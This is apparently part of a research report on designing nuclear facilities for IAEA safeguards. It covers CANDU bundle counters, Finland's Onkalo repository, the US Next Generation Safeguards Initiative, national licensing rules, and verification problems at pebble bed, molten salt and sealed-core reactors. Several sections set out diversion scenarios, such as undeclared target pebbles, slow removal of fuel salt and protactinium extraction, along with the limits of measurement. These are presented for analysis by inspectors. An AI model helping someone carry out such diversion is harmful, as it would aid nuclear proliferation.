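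J-MOX therefore continues the sharing of equipment that caused so much trouble at Rokkasho, but the parties plan for it from the start. Since 2006 a joint technical committee has reviewed the requirements, designs and test results for shared equipment before work moves to the next stage. This equipment includes the operator's system for measuring material left in the glove boxes, where the IAEA has to find a way to split the electronic signal securely and authenticate its own copy. The parties can also use a three-dimensional model of the building to agree where equipment will go before builders pour the concrete.

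Planning early has had drawbacks here too. JNFL suspended construction after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and did not resume work on the main process building until September 2022, under new safety rules. The IAEA had based its budget on a start in 2012, so it had to reassess its costs. It now also has to consider that some equipment may age in storage and some software may be out of date before the plant opens. Cameras are a smaller risk because the agency can use them elsewhere and buy others later. For a project likely to be late, it seems sensible to fix the spaces, cable routes and interfaces early and to buy the electronics as late as possible.

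J-MOX is still unfinished. JNFL officially aims to complete it in fiscal 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*, and JNFL's January 2026 plan puts the first fuel in fiscal 2030.

### Counting bundles at CANDU reactors

The CANDU reactor, a Canadian design that uses heavy water and natural uranium, has a much longer operating record. Its fuel bundles, each about half a metre long, sit in hundreds of horizontal channels. Machines replace bundles while the reactor is running, typically on most days. Inspectors therefore cannot seal the core for a year or more, as they do at a light water reactor, or be present for every refuelling.

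A spent bundle contains only about 70 g of plutonium, so it takes more than a hundred bundles to obtain a significant quantity. But a 700 MWe reactor discharges roughly that many in a week. A State could also try to send fuel from the core somewhere other than the storage bay.

Two instruments track irradiated fuel on its way from the reactor to the storage bay. The core discharge monitor uses radiation detectors near the reactor to register fuel as it leaves a channel and enters the refuelling machine. The bundle counter has several detectors along the route to the bay. Each passing bundle triggers them in sequence, so the record shows the number of bundles and their direction of travel. Inspectors compare the two records with the operator's declarations. If 16 bundles leave the core and only 8 reach the bay, the operator has to account for the other 8. Cameras cover the bay.

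The detectors need to be close to the fuel route, behind suitable shielding, with cables running out to recording equipment that inspectors can reach. Canada began developing the equipment with the IAEA in the late 1970s, and it has long been in routine use. Utilities in Canada, Argentina, China, Romania and South Korea run CANDU reactors today.

Verification is much easier at CANDU reactors than at Rokkasho. Refuelling is frequent, but the material stays in sealed bundles that each give a strong radiation signal. An instrument can count 16 bundles exactly, whereas any measurement of 8 tonnes of dissolved plutonium has some error. The success of CANDU monitoring is good evidence that designers can make a facility that handles countable items verifiable without inspectors constantly on site, but it is little evidence about facilities that process material in bulk.

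### Fuel that nobody will check again

In Finland's project, inspectors have only one practical opportunity to verify the fuel. At Olkiluoto, on the west coast, the waste company Posiva will seal spent fuel in iron and copper canisters in an encapsulation plant. It will then place the canisters in the Onkalo repository, more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock, surround them with clay and fill in the tunnels. A few years later, inspectors would have to excavate a doubtful canister to check it.

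The planned 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel will fill about 3,300 canisters, or nearly 2 tonnes per canister. The spent fuel is a little under 1% plutonium, so each canister holds roughly two significant quantities.

Inspectors will therefore verify the fuel before it enters the encapsulation plant and then maintain continuity of knowledge until burial. These checks have to be more sensitive than the usual storage pool inspection, which relies on the glow of spent fuel in water and can't detect a few missing rods. Finnish specialists and the IAEA have worked on a gamma tomograph, which uses the radiation from an assembly to image its individual rods.

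*Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories*, by the IAEA's Lam Redondo, describes two further techniques that could help. A laser could record the surface of the weld on a canister's lid, which is irregular enough to identify the canister and would change if someone opened it. Seismic sensors could detect digging towards the repository from outside. Such digging is a concern because the repository will eventually hold thousands of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the State owns the territory around it.

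The IAEA started its project for the two Finnish facilities in 2012, working with Euratom, whose inspectors verify nuclear material in the European Union, and with Finland's regulator, STUK. Murtezi, Zein and colleagues say in *Getting ready for final disposal of spent fuel in Finland* that the international inspectorates consulted the national authority and the operator "from the inception stages". This is clearest for the encapsulation plant, where construction began in 2019. At Onkalo, the project started before the government granted the construction licence in 2015, but excavation had already begun in 2004, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Finlandia acerca a Onkalo a su apertura*.

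Marko Hämäläinen, who heads nuclear materials safeguards at STUK, told Lam Redondo in 2023 that the early work reduces the need for retrofits and saves resources for everyone involved. He is well placed to know, but he spoke before either facility had opened and gave no figures.

Finland's government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, as Posiva announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). Posiva must still finish its tests, and STUK must carry out an inspection before disposal can begin. In August Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of the year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). After receiving the licence, it gave no detailed schedule for starting disposal, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The safeguards approach is therefore untested in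 routine disposal, which should eventually reach up to 60 canisters a year.

### What Tokai can tell us

None of these projects can be compared with a plant of the same design built at about the same time without early work on safeguards, so nobody can say how much money or inspection effort that work saved. Most of the accounts also come from people who took part in the projects.

The nearest thing to a comparison is the older reprocessing plant at Tokai, which began operating in 1978. The IAEA had little or no say in its early design. Ehinger and Johnson describe the first safeguards retrofits there as either unusable or inadequate. In 1987 the agency began a 28-item improvement plan that took about ten years. Adding data cables to the finished plant was nearly impossible, and the parties concluded that an acceptable unattended sampling system would be too intrusive and expensive to install.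 While the plant was running, the IAEA kept an inspector there on all three shifts.

Rokkasho has the cables, unattended sampling and monitoring that Tokai lacked, so early planning made some difference. But Rokkasho is also newer, with far better electronics and much more money for safeguards, and its designers could learn from Tokai's mistakes. It still needed costly changes to shared instruments, the data system and the input tank.

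Those changes suggest that the date of the first meeting matters less than what the parties can decide there. The IAEA saw Rokkasho's plans early, but it could not yet specify its requirements, and the operator's contracts left little room to meet them. A buyer could ask the IAEA for its requirements before signing with the supplier, and write the right to make safeguards changes into the contract. CANDU stations might provide better evidence of the savings from early design, because the oldest ones predate the monitoring equipment and later ones do not. Comparing the cost of installing the same instruments at older and newer stations would isolate the effect of early design better than comparing Tokai with Rokkasho.

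## The US Next Generation Safeguards Initiative and other national programmes

The IAEA can advise designers but has no power over them, so a government that wants safeguards by design to become routine has to get its own industry to adopt it. The United States has made the best-documented attempt, although it has few safeguards obligations itself.

### How the initiative began

In 2007 the US government expected to build several new plants for recycling spent fuel, including one that would have reprocessed 3,000 tonnes a year, nearly four times Rokkasho's capacity. Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007), a team from seven national laboratories, studied how the IAEA might verify such plants in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities*. They urged the Energy Department to design in safeguards from the earliest conceptual stage. They also wanted the IAEA to share more instruments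 with operators and insist on strict independence only for the most important ones. Michael Ehinger, one of the team, had become more cautious by 2009, when he and Johnson recommended separate instruments wherever possible.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that handles nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, was meanwhile reviewing the whole safeguards system. According to NNSA's *International Safeguards*, the number of safeguarded facilities had more than tripled in 25 years, and the amount of high-enriched uranium and separated plutonium under safeguards had grown sixfold. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget had stayed almost flat in real terms, and many of its senior inspectors were close to retirement. The reviewers' main recommendation was a multi-year Next Generation Safeguards Initiative.

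According to Scheinman's *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative* (2008), Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman had already promised such a programme at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2007. The NNSA launched the initiative on 11 September 2008 (Crail, *U.S. Launches New Safeguards Initiative*) and held a two-day conference with experts from eleven countries and the IAEA.

Safeguards by design was a small part of the initiative. NNSA's *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative*, a fact sheet, lists five sub-programmes, and work with designers came under the one for concepts and approaches. The other four covered policy, technology, the training of specialists, and cooperation with more than 25 foreign partners. Stern and Pepper (2013) quote Energy Secretary Steven Chu as saying that the initiative and the US support programme together gave the IAEA's safeguards department over $25 million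 a year. He did not say how much of this went to design work.

### The Idaho process

Idaho National Laboratory led a team that tried to turn safeguards by design into a procedure. The team started with the Energy Department's own construction projects, which need formal approvals, called critical decisions, between the conceptual, preliminary and final designs and again before construction. *Institutionalizing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Alexander and colleagues, 2009) sets out what a project would have to do about IAEA safeguards before each approval.

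Under their process, the project appoints a safeguards team during planning, before conceptual design begins. The team puts safeguards into the project's written requirements and takes part when the designers compare processes and layouts. It then writes reports similar to the safety reports a nuclear project already needs, and warns the project director about unresolved problems that could affect cost or schedule. The designers repeat this cycle in more detail at each stage.

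The process starts so early because the first choices are the hardest to reverse. In *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities*, Bjornard, Bari and colleagues (2009) estimated that conceptual design makes up about 8% of a system's life-cycle cost, but that the chosen concept commits the owner to 70–80% of the life-cycle cost. These general figures from systems engineering support involving safeguards specialists early, but they do not measure how much money that would save at a nuclear plant.

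The Energy Department had recently made a similar change for safety. In the mid-2000s several of its large projects ran late and over budget, and an independent federal board pressed it to resolve safety problems earlier in design. According to *International Development of Safeguards and Security by Design of Nuclear Facilities* (Hebditch, Third and colleagues, 2010), the department issued a standard in March 2008 that requires safety reports on the conceptual and preliminary designs. The department must approve these reports before the project moves to the next phase.

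Safeguards had no comparable support. *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors* (Mayhew, 2024) cites a 2010 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study that found the pressures behind the safety reform much stronger, because senior officials were too committed to it to let it fail. American owners also had little reason to fear an expensive safeguards retrofit. The government had listed more than 280 facilities as eligible for IAEA safeguards by 2007, but in 2009 the IAEA was not applying them at any commercial nuclear plant in the country.

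Bjornard and colleagues thought their process would work under almost any regulator. They doubted it would spread without a formal requirement or convincing evidence of its value, and they found neither. They proposed a trial on an Energy Department project and a study of ways to make the process mandatory. They also listed barriers that better procedures could not remove, such as companies' trade secrets and the sensitivity of safeguards information.

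### Guidance without a showcase

Los Alamos National Laboratory's abstract for *Next generation safeguards initiative (NGSI) program plan for safeguards by design* (2010) lists three aims: identify good practice, find ways to improve on it, and make safeguards by design a global norm. The United States would pursue the third through workshops, contacts with industry and the IAEA, and the example of its own new facilities.

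The recycling plants in the 2007 study never provided the example, because the government gave up its plans for commercial recycling in 2009 and none of the plants was built. The programme therefore had to rely on advice and persuasion.

In December 2010 the NNSA hosted about 100 people from 13 countries in Washington, including staff from reactor, enrichment, fuel and reprocessing companies. *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards* (Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues, 2011) describes four working groups that drafted advice on centrifuge enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and mixed-oxide fuel factories.

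The IAEA keeps its safeguards approaches for individual plants confidential, and companies normally deal with it through their governments. Participants in the discussions noted that a designer who wanted to plan for inspection therefore had little published guidance and no established way to ask the agency directly. They asked the agency to publish advice for each type of plant. They also asked for documented cases in which early work on safeguards had saved a company time or money. Designers had made the same request at an IAEA workshop in 2008, according to Hebditch and colleagues.

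The IAEA met the first request with its own guidance series, and the American laboratories wrote more specialised documents. NNSA lists guidance on dry storage of spent fuel, natural uranium conversion plants, research reactors and pebble-fuelled high-temperature reactors, along with a method for assessing how easily inspectors could safeguard a new design. The second request is still largely unmet.

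### What became of the initiative

The NNSA's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2017) still listed the initiative. The NNSA now helps reactor designers through programmes with other names. *Safeguards and Security by Design for A/SMRs at Argonne* (Gariazzo, 2026) describes two current ones, Advanced Reactor International Safeguards Engagement, which deals with IAEA safeguards, and International Nuclear Security of Advanced Reactors, which deals with protection against theft and sabotage.

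A company can send staff to introductory courses or ask laboratory specialists to assess its design. The specialists can also prepare the company for talks with the IAEA and help to run those talks. In June 2026, the NNSA announced a four-day workshop for US developers, which Gariazzo's schedule lists at Idaho National Laboratory in the week of 21 September. Argonne National Laboratory planned practical courses on safeguards in October 2026 and on security in March 2027.

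The individual assessments usually take place under non-disclosure agreements, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Nexus*. Companies would probably not share their designs otherwise. But confidentiality makes it harder to publish the evidence of savings that designers have wanted since 2008, so a successful project may persuade only the company that took part.

The NNSA's case to industry relies heavily on exports. In a presentation to reactor developers, NNSA (2021) promised fewer retrofits, less risk to schedules and licensing, and a better position in the world market. This argument is much stronger for a company that hopes to sell to a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement than for one that expects to build only in the United States.

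### A programme for domestic rules

The Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy runs a separate Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security programme. In its title, "safeguards" mainly means domestic material control and accounting, the operator's own system for tracking nuclear material and detecting theft or loss. The State uses the rules for this system to check on the operator, whereas IAEA safeguards are a check on the State itself.

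The programme helps developers meet US requirements for material control and accounting, physical protection and cybersecurity, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *ARSS Roadmap* (2024). It also gives the regulator technical evidence and encourages companies to consider these requirements early in design. This work can still help IAEA inspectors, because a plant that measures its material accurately for its own regulator will have better records to verify, and both the regulator and the IAEA may be able to use a well-placed measuring point. But a design can satisfy the US rules without providing a place for an IAEA camera or a secure way to send its data.

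*PPS Alignment Between DOE-NE and NRC* (Evans, 2026) describes a newer difficulty, which concerns physical protection. Companies in two of the Energy Department's pilot programmes, one for reactors and one for fuel production, first need the department's authorisation. To operate commercially, they then need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has different requirements. A company that designs only for the first approval may have to change its plant to obtain the second.

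The laboratories are still trying to make early work on safeguards easier for designers. The conference programme in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2026) lists a talk on 1 June 2026, "Safeguards-by-Design (SBD) Specifications Checklist", by six specialists from Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Bjornard and colleagues noted in 2009 that safeguards obligations are difficult to translate into requirements an engineer can use. A good checklist could help with this, but it cannot by itself oblige anyone to apply the requirements.

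### What regulators require before construction

A licensing rule could require developers to design for safeguards. Comparing countries is complicated because a regulator may consider safeguards in an optional review, require a safeguards plan with the construction application, or ask for information only after approving the design.

**Canada.** The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission offers vendors an optional design review before anyone applies for a licence. The review includes safeguards, so a vendor can learn about a problem while the design is still easy to change. Later, any company applying for a licence to construct a reactor, including a small modular reactor, must by law describe the measures it proposes to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreement.

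**United Kingdom.** The generic design assessment is also voluntary and comes before a licence for a particular site. Regulators began the second step for the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, in December 2024, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation reported on safeguards separately in *Step 2 Assessment of Safeguards* (2025). Safeguards are therefore a formal part of the design review before construction, even though the country is a nuclear-weapon State. However, the assessment does not oblige vendors to start considering safeguards at the concept stage.

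In Finland, an applicant for a construction licence has long had to give the regulator, STUK, a safeguards plan along with its preliminary safety report. The plan is due before construction, but the applicant may have settled much of the design by then. Finland was reforming its nuclear legislation in 2024, so the details may change.

**South Korea** does not include safeguards design information in its licensing documents, according to *Consideration of a Regulatory Framework for Safeguards in SMRs* (Yoo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024). A licensee must submit a preliminary design information questionnaire seven months before construction starts, and further design information within a month of receiving its construction permit. Before the plant operates, the regulator must also approve its material accounting rules, but these cover organisation, procedures and training rather than the building.

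South Korea also lets a developer get a standard design approved before anyone has chosen a site. SMART100 received this approval in 2024, before KAERI had submitted its safeguards report to the IAEA. Yoo and colleagues, who work at the country's non-proliferation agency, propose requiring developers to submit design information with their applications, by amending either the Nuclear Safety Act or the more detailed notices issued under it. Changing a notice would be easier, but the existing notice applies to users of nuclear material, and a company with only a design may not count as a user.

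**European Union.** Euratom does not license reactors, so its deadlines run alongside national licensing. Under its 2005 regulation, the operator of a larger new installation had to notify the European Commission at least 200 days before construction began and submit the full technical description at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The Commission revised the regulation in 2025.

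### Whether any State requires safeguards by design

Mayhew, of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, wrote in 2024 that no State was on record as requiring designers to practise safeguards by design as part of licensing. Mayhew also found no government that required it before licensing a reactor for export.

The first finding is compatible with the Canadian and Finnish rules only if safeguards by design means considering safeguards from the concept stage. Both countries require an applicant to address safeguards before construction, but neither rule prevents a designer from ignoring them until the application is due. If a plan submitted before construction were enough, Canada and Finland would already have been exceptions to the finding in 2024.

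The British assessment does not contradict the finding either, because vendors enter it voluntarily, and the South Korean changes were only proposals in 2024. However, the finding predates the revised Euratom regulation and may no longer hold in the European Union, so it is safest to treat it as a description of the law in 2024.

In a 2024 conference paper on small and advanced reactors, Eftekhari found that many national laws do not specifically require designers to consider security in the early stages either. But a regulator can refuse to license a plant with inadequate protection, whereas a State that neglects safeguards during design still has to accept them later, usually after designers have made the choices that determine their cost.

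Exports leave another gap. A company in a nuclear-weapon State might design a small reactor, fuel it in a factory, seal the core and ship the complete unit to a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The buyer must inform the IAEA only once it decides to build, when the design may have been finished for years. The exporting State does not have to let inspectors verify the fuel before the company seals it in, and Mayhew points out that it is unclear who should supply the early design information.

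## Reactors whose fuel cannot simply be counted

Counting fuel works at a light water reactor because the fuel stays in a few hundred large, numbered assemblies and inspectors can seal the core between refuellings. *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses of neutrino detectors, reports that the safeguards experts interviewed saw no gaps in the existing tools for this kind of accounting.

Counting also spares inspectors a difficult measurement. A reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium, so the amounts in the fuel change every day. If an assembly is intact, nobody has removed plutonium from it, and inspectors can accept a calculated figure for its contents. With loose fuel they would have to close a balance with two more terms than the one for a bulk plant:

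MUF = opening inventory + receipts + production − consumption − shipments − closing inventory

Production and consumption come from a computer model of the reactor, and any error in the model goes straight into MUF.

Even a small water-cooled reactor can make counting harder, for instance if the operator stacks short spent assemblies in the pool so that the upper ones hide the lower ones. But the greatest difficulties come from designs whose fuel has no serial numbers, is not solid, or stays out of sight for a decade.

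### Pebble beds: where the material is

A pebble bed reactor runs on graphite pebbles 4 to 6 cm across, each containing thousands of coated grains of uranium fuel. The pebbles carry no identification. In gas-cooled designs they sink slowly through the core, and a machine takes them out at the bottom, measures each one, and sends it back for another pass or on to storage.

The only commercial plant of this type is China's HTR-PM at Shidaowan in Shandong province, which entered commercial operation in December 2023. Its two reactors drive one 210 MWe turbine. World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* gives more than 400,000 pebbles per reactor, while Nuclear Engineering International gives 245,000. The larger figure fits the core dimensions in *Spent fuel management in HTR-PM* (Li, 2025). A cylinder 3 m wide and 11 m high holds about 420,000 pebbles 6 cm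 in diameter if they fill 61% of the space, which is typical of loosely packed spheres.

China's government approved a larger version with six reactors, the HTR-PM600S, in August 2024. In December 2023, the US regulator approved construction of Kairos Power's Hermes, a small test reactor with pebble fuel and a salt coolant. X-energy plans to build four of its gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas.

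A single pebble contains very little nuclear material. A fresh Xe-100 pebble has 7 g of uranium enriched to 15.5%, which makes it HALEU, a fuel whose weapons potential is a dispute of its own. The number of pebbles in a significant quantity is then:

7 g × 0.155 ≈ 1.085 g of uranium-235 per pebble

75,000 g ÷ 1.085 g ≈ 69,000 pebbles

Those pebbles would weigh about 14 tonnes. They would supply one Xe-100 for about fourteen months, or the four-reactor plant for less than four months. An HTR-PM pebble also contains 7 g of uranium, but it is enriched to only 8.5%, so about 126,000 pebbles would be needed for the same amount of uranium-235.

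The best public figures for plutonium in spent fuel come from the PBMR-400, a South African design that was never built. *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting for Pebble Bed Reactors* (Kovacic, Gibbs and colleagues, 2023) gives a calculated average of 0.124 g of plutonium per spent pebble, so a significant quantity would take about 64,000 pebbles. *Pebble Bed Modular Reactor Safeguards* (Boyer, Beddingfield and colleagues, 2010) gives two values for the same design, 0.12 g and 0.154 g, which put a significant quantity at about 67,000 and 52,000 pebbles.

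Diversion would be easier than these numbers suggest, because pebbles would be taken in bulk rather than one by one. The HTR-PM's storage canisters hold 40,000 pebbles each, according to Li. At roughly 0.1 g of plutonium per pebble, two canisters contain a significant quantity. Each of the PBMR's ten storage tanks would have held 620,000 pebbles, or more than nine significant quantities.

A single pebble matters for security, however, because a thief might want a spent one for a dirty bomb. Kovacic and colleagues compare the radiation from a spent pebble with that from the two most dangerous categories of radioactive source. The operator therefore has to keep track of individual pebbles, while the IAEA can work with thousands at a time.

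### What a burnup measurement can tell inspectors

Inspectors can tolerate some miscounting of pebbles. The HTR-PM's two reactors discharge about 800 spent pebbles a day, or 292,000 in a year of uninterrupted operation. A counter that missed 1% of them would leave about 2,900 pebbles uncounted, containing 0.3 kg of plutonium. Identifying pebbles is harder than counting them, because a graphite dummy, a half-used fuel pebble and a pebble of natural uranium can all be the same size.

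The best clue is burnup, the energy the fuel has produced per tonne of uranium it originally contained. The operator needs this figure anyway to decide whether to return a pebble to the core. The usual method is to measure the gamma rays from caesium-137, a fission product that uranium-235 and plutonium-239 yield in nearly equal proportions.

McElroy, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Burnup Monitoring for Pebble Bed Reactor Systems*, explain why a pebble's burnup is difficult to measure. The instrument has less than a minute per pebble. The pebble has been out of the core for only 100 to 200 hours, and the dose rate at its surface may be as high as 10 sieverts per hour. Short-lived fission products emit gamma rays at energies close to those from caesium, so the operator needs a germanium detector to tell them apart. But such a detector saturates at a few tens of microsieverts per hour. In the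 team's simulation, it had to be placed 6 m away behind thick lead, facing the pebble through a hole 4 mm wide. Neutrons from the reactor would also wear it out, and the operator might have to replace it several times a year.

The team expects a precision of about 2% from a 30-second measurement. This is a forecast of how the system would perform beside a running reactor, based on simulated pebbles and laboratory measurements of small fuel samples, including one that had cooled for about three years. The HTR-PM measures every pebble in service, but Li does not report how accurate the measurements are.

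Neutron counting could complement the gamma measurement, and the same Oak Ridge team tried to test it. They put a small detector into a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material, and placed irradiated fuel samples in front of it. They expected about 30 counts per second from the samples, but spent fuel rods elsewhere in the cell produced 2,200, and the team obtained no reliable data. A detector near a reactor would also pick up strong background radiation.

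Other researchers are trying to extract more from the gamma spectrum with machine learning. *Burnup Measurement using Bent Crystal Diffraction Spectrometers for Pebble Bed Reactors* (Kolaja, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) simulates the use of curved crystals to filter out all but a few useful gamma lines. Its best model explained 99.5% of the variation in burnup, though only on synthetic spectra. *Prototyping of a Machine Learning–Based Burnup Measurement Capability for Pebble Bed Reactor* (2025) reports a typical error below 5 megawatt-days per kilogram of uranium after two hours of cooling if the enrichment is known, and below 9 if it is not. For a pebble retired at a burnup of 90, those limits are about 6% and 10%. The larger one is more relevant to the IAEA, because inspectors can't rely on the State's declared enrichment. Work on pebble measurements continues, with papers from Lawrence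 Livermore and Oak Ridge national laboratories in the programme of an American Nuclear Society meeting in August 2026.

Even a perfect burnup reading would not show exactly how much plutonium a pebble contains. Gariazzo and Chirayath (2023), in *Assessing a Comprehensive Material Control and Accounting Approach*, point out that two pebbles with the same burnup can contain different amounts of plutonium, because they take different routes through the core and are exposed to different numbers of neutrons. Most of this variation averages out in a large batch. In the model that Kovacic and colleagues used, a canister of 2,000 spent pebbles contains 248.4 g of plutonium, give or take 0.26 g (0.1%).

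A mistake in the model itself would not average out. At 0.1 g per pebble, the HTR-PM would discharge about 29 kg of plutonium a year. If the model underestimated this by 2%, about 0.6 kg a year would go unrecorded, and after fourteen years the total would reach a significant quantity. Destructive analysis of a random sample of spent pebbles could reveal such a bias.

### Target pebbles, broken pebbles and lost continuity

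Instead of taking spent fuel, a State could feed in undeclared pebbles of natural or depleted uranium and withdraw them for the plutonium that forms inside. Boyer and colleagues cite a calculation that about 20,000 such pebbles would yield a significant quantity, less than half the number of ordinary spent pebbles needed. *Nu Tools* mentions documented cases of this kind of misuse at research reactors, which IAEA safeguards did not detect.

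Continuous refuelling helps inspectors detect target pebbles. A pebble bed gets new fuel every day, so it runs with little more fuel than it needs to sustain the chain reaction. Target pebbles absorb neutrons, so the operator would have to add extra fuel to keep the power up. Inspectors who monitor both the power and the fuel supply could notice the extra fuel.

Broken pebbles need separate arrangements. The machine below the PBMR's core would have removed damaged or undersized spheres. A pebble leaving the core could have gone back into it, to the spent fuel tanks, to a store for spheres without fuel, to a store for broken ones, or to a laboratory for examination. Inspectors would have to monitor all five routes. They cannot count fragments as pebbles, so they would probably have to weigh the fragments and measure their radiation. Otherwise a State could declare good pebbles broken and remove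 them from the count. The IAEA has dealt with similar routes at research reactors and reprocessing plants, but rarely at a power station. The start-up period is harder still to monitor, because the core is then half full of graphite dummies that the operator gradually replaces with fuel.

Boyer and colleagues are most concerned about seals or cameras failing. If that happens at a light water reactor, inspectors can recount the fuel at the next refuelling. At a pebble bed reactor, nobody can enter a tank of 600,000 spent pebbles or empty a running core, so the IAEA might never regain continuity of knowledge and could miss its detection goals for the rest of the plant's life.

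The paper argues that the plant is closer to a fuel factory than to an ordinary reactor, and that inspectors should verify its fuel partly by measuring it in bulk. For example, a radiation gauge could show how full each tank is if the designer left a channel for it. Sealed containers would help with both fresh and spent fuel. Fresh pebbles for the PBMR were to arrive in drums of up to 1,000. With drums that size, an inspector could check a significant quantity of Xe-100 fuel by examining the seals on 69 drums. Smaller spent fuel canisters would limit how much has to be remeasured after a seal fails, but the operator would have more of them to handle.

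The IAEA selected the HTR-PM for safeguards in September 2017, when the plant's design was complete and its construction nearly so. Wang, Doo and colleagues report in *Implementation of Safeguards Measures at the High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Pebble-Bed Module* that the late selection caused difficulties for the operator and the agency, and they propose design changes for exported units. By offering the plant, China gave the IAEA a chance to develop its methods before a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement buys such a reactor.

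The plant's designers were less worried. In *Safeguard challenges and consideration on nuclear safeguards for HTR-PM*, Liu, Xia and colleagues concede that pebbles are difficult to trace but argue that the fuel is unattractive for weapons because its coated grains are hard to reprocess. That may make a State less likely to use the fuel for weapons, but it doesn't help an inspector find out whether pebbles are missing. Whitlock and colleagues warn that inherent resistance to proliferation does not necessarily make safeguards simpler.

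### Molten salt: fuel with nothing to count

Hermes uses molten salt only to carry heat away from solid pebbles. In most molten salt designs, the salt is also the fuel, with uranium dissolved in it. The mixture circulates between the core and a heat exchanger. *Applications of Fission* (2024) notes that many designs also replace and reprocess the fuel more or less continuously, so the standard techniques do not apply.

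At any moment, nuclear material may be in the core, the pumps, the heat exchanger, the drain tanks or the clean-up equipment. Some also stays behind as frozen salt on pipe walls and in valves. An operator can measure the concentration of nuclear material quite well from a sample, because the flow keeps the salt mixed. The total amount of salt is harder to determine, because its volume changes with temperature and gas bubbles, and a level reading does not include salt that has solidified in the pipes.

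The consequences for accounting are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the salt contains 400 kg of plutonium after some years of operation, and the operator can measure the total with a standard error of 1%, or 4 kg. MUF depends on the difference between two such inventories:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 kg

By the standard applied to Rokkasho, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is 3.29 × 5.7 kg, or about 19 kg. That is more than two significant quantities, even before adding the error in calculated production.

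Closing the material balance more often would help much less than at a reprocessing plant, because most of the error comes from measuring the inventory, which is just as large after a month as after a year. Some of that error would cancel if the instruments were wrong by the same amount at the start and end of the balance period.

A State could exploit this uncertainty by drawing off a little salt at a time, through a sampling line or the clean-up system. The composition changes constantly as fuel fissions and the operator adds more, so a slightly lower concentration would not stand out. The designer can reduce the number of pipes through which salt can leave the shielded area and put flow and radiation monitors on the rest. Drain tanks of accurately known volume would let inspectors measure most of the salt at rest whenever the reactor stops. Whitlock and colleagues say that process monitoring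 equipment for molten salt reactors may have to be custom-made.

Thorium designs add another difficulty. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but when it absorbs a neutron it becomes thorium-233, which soon decays to protactinium-233. The protactinium decays, with a half-life of about 27 days, to uranium-233, a good reactor fuel for which the significant quantity is only 8 kg. Protactinium left in the core absorbs neutrons that could otherwise produce more fuel, so some designers want to extract it from the salt and let it decay elsewhere.

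This would produce separated uranium-233 outside the reactor. The IAEA's definition of nuclear material includes thorium and uranium but not protactinium, so the material would leave the accounts when the operator extracted it and reappear as it decayed. About half would have become uranium after 27 days and 90% after three months, while the timeliness goal for separated uranium-233 is one month. Inspectors would have to monitor the protactinium, or at least the vessel that holds it. A designer could avoid the problem by leaving the protactinium in the salt, but the reactor would then produce less fuel.

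*Antineutrino Monitoring of Thorium Reactors* (2015) examines whether inspectors outside a reactor could detect the removal of uranium-233. Fission products emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost any shielding, and their number and energies depend on which isotopes are fissioning. A detector near the reactor could therefore track changes in the fuel without touching the salt. However, it would respond only to material in the core, so it could not directly measure uranium or protactinium in a storage tank.

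The IAEA has no operating experience from commercial molten salt reactors. In 2023 China licensed the operation of a 2 MW (thermal) experimental reactor that uses thorium in Gansu province, and in 2024 the US regulator approved construction of a small liquid-fuelled research reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas. Both reactors are in nuclear-weapon States.

### Sealed cores and floating plants

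If a company ships a small reactor with the fuel already sealed inside and takes it back years later, the customer never handles fuel, which removes many opportunities for diversion. But inspectors' best chance to examine the fuel then comes before shipment.

IAEA inspectors would need to measure the fuel at the factory, watch workers load it, compare the vessel with its drawings and attach their seals. After delivery, they could check the seals and the surrounding plant. Without access to the factory, the IAEA would have to rely on documents to establish what the core contained. Radiation measurements through a thick steel vessel might confirm the presence of fuel but would probably not reveal a few missing rods or an added target.

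If the factory is in a nuclear-weapon State, inspectors have no automatic right to enter it. Whitlock and colleagues expect that such supply arrangements may require negotiations among several States. A customer could strengthen its position by making IAEA access to the factory a condition of purchase.

Once the reactor is running, inspectors may not see the fuel for many years. *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a project description from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, contrasts cores that run for ten years or more with safeguards approaches based on refuelling every year or two. The timeliness goal for plutonium in a core is three months, so over ten years the IAEA would have to reach the same conclusion forty times without looking inside the core. If a seal failed in the third year, inspectors might be unable to verify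 the core again until it returned to the factory.

Long-lived cores are also easier to misuse in one respect. They must start with more fissile material than the chain reaction needs, because none is added later, and the operator uses neutron absorbers to offset the excess. Whitlock and colleagues point out that this excess could accommodate targets. If a State managed to insert uranium targets, they could absorb the spare neutrons and the reactor would run more or less as before. In a pebble bed, by contrast, targets soon increase the demand for fuel.

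A designer can reduce the risk by leaving out channels that someone could use to insert a target, and by putting every remaining opening where inspectors can seal it. Inspectors would probably want two independent types of seal, as on spent fuel casks. A power monitor under IAEA control would show unexpected shutdowns, during which someone might have opened the vessel.

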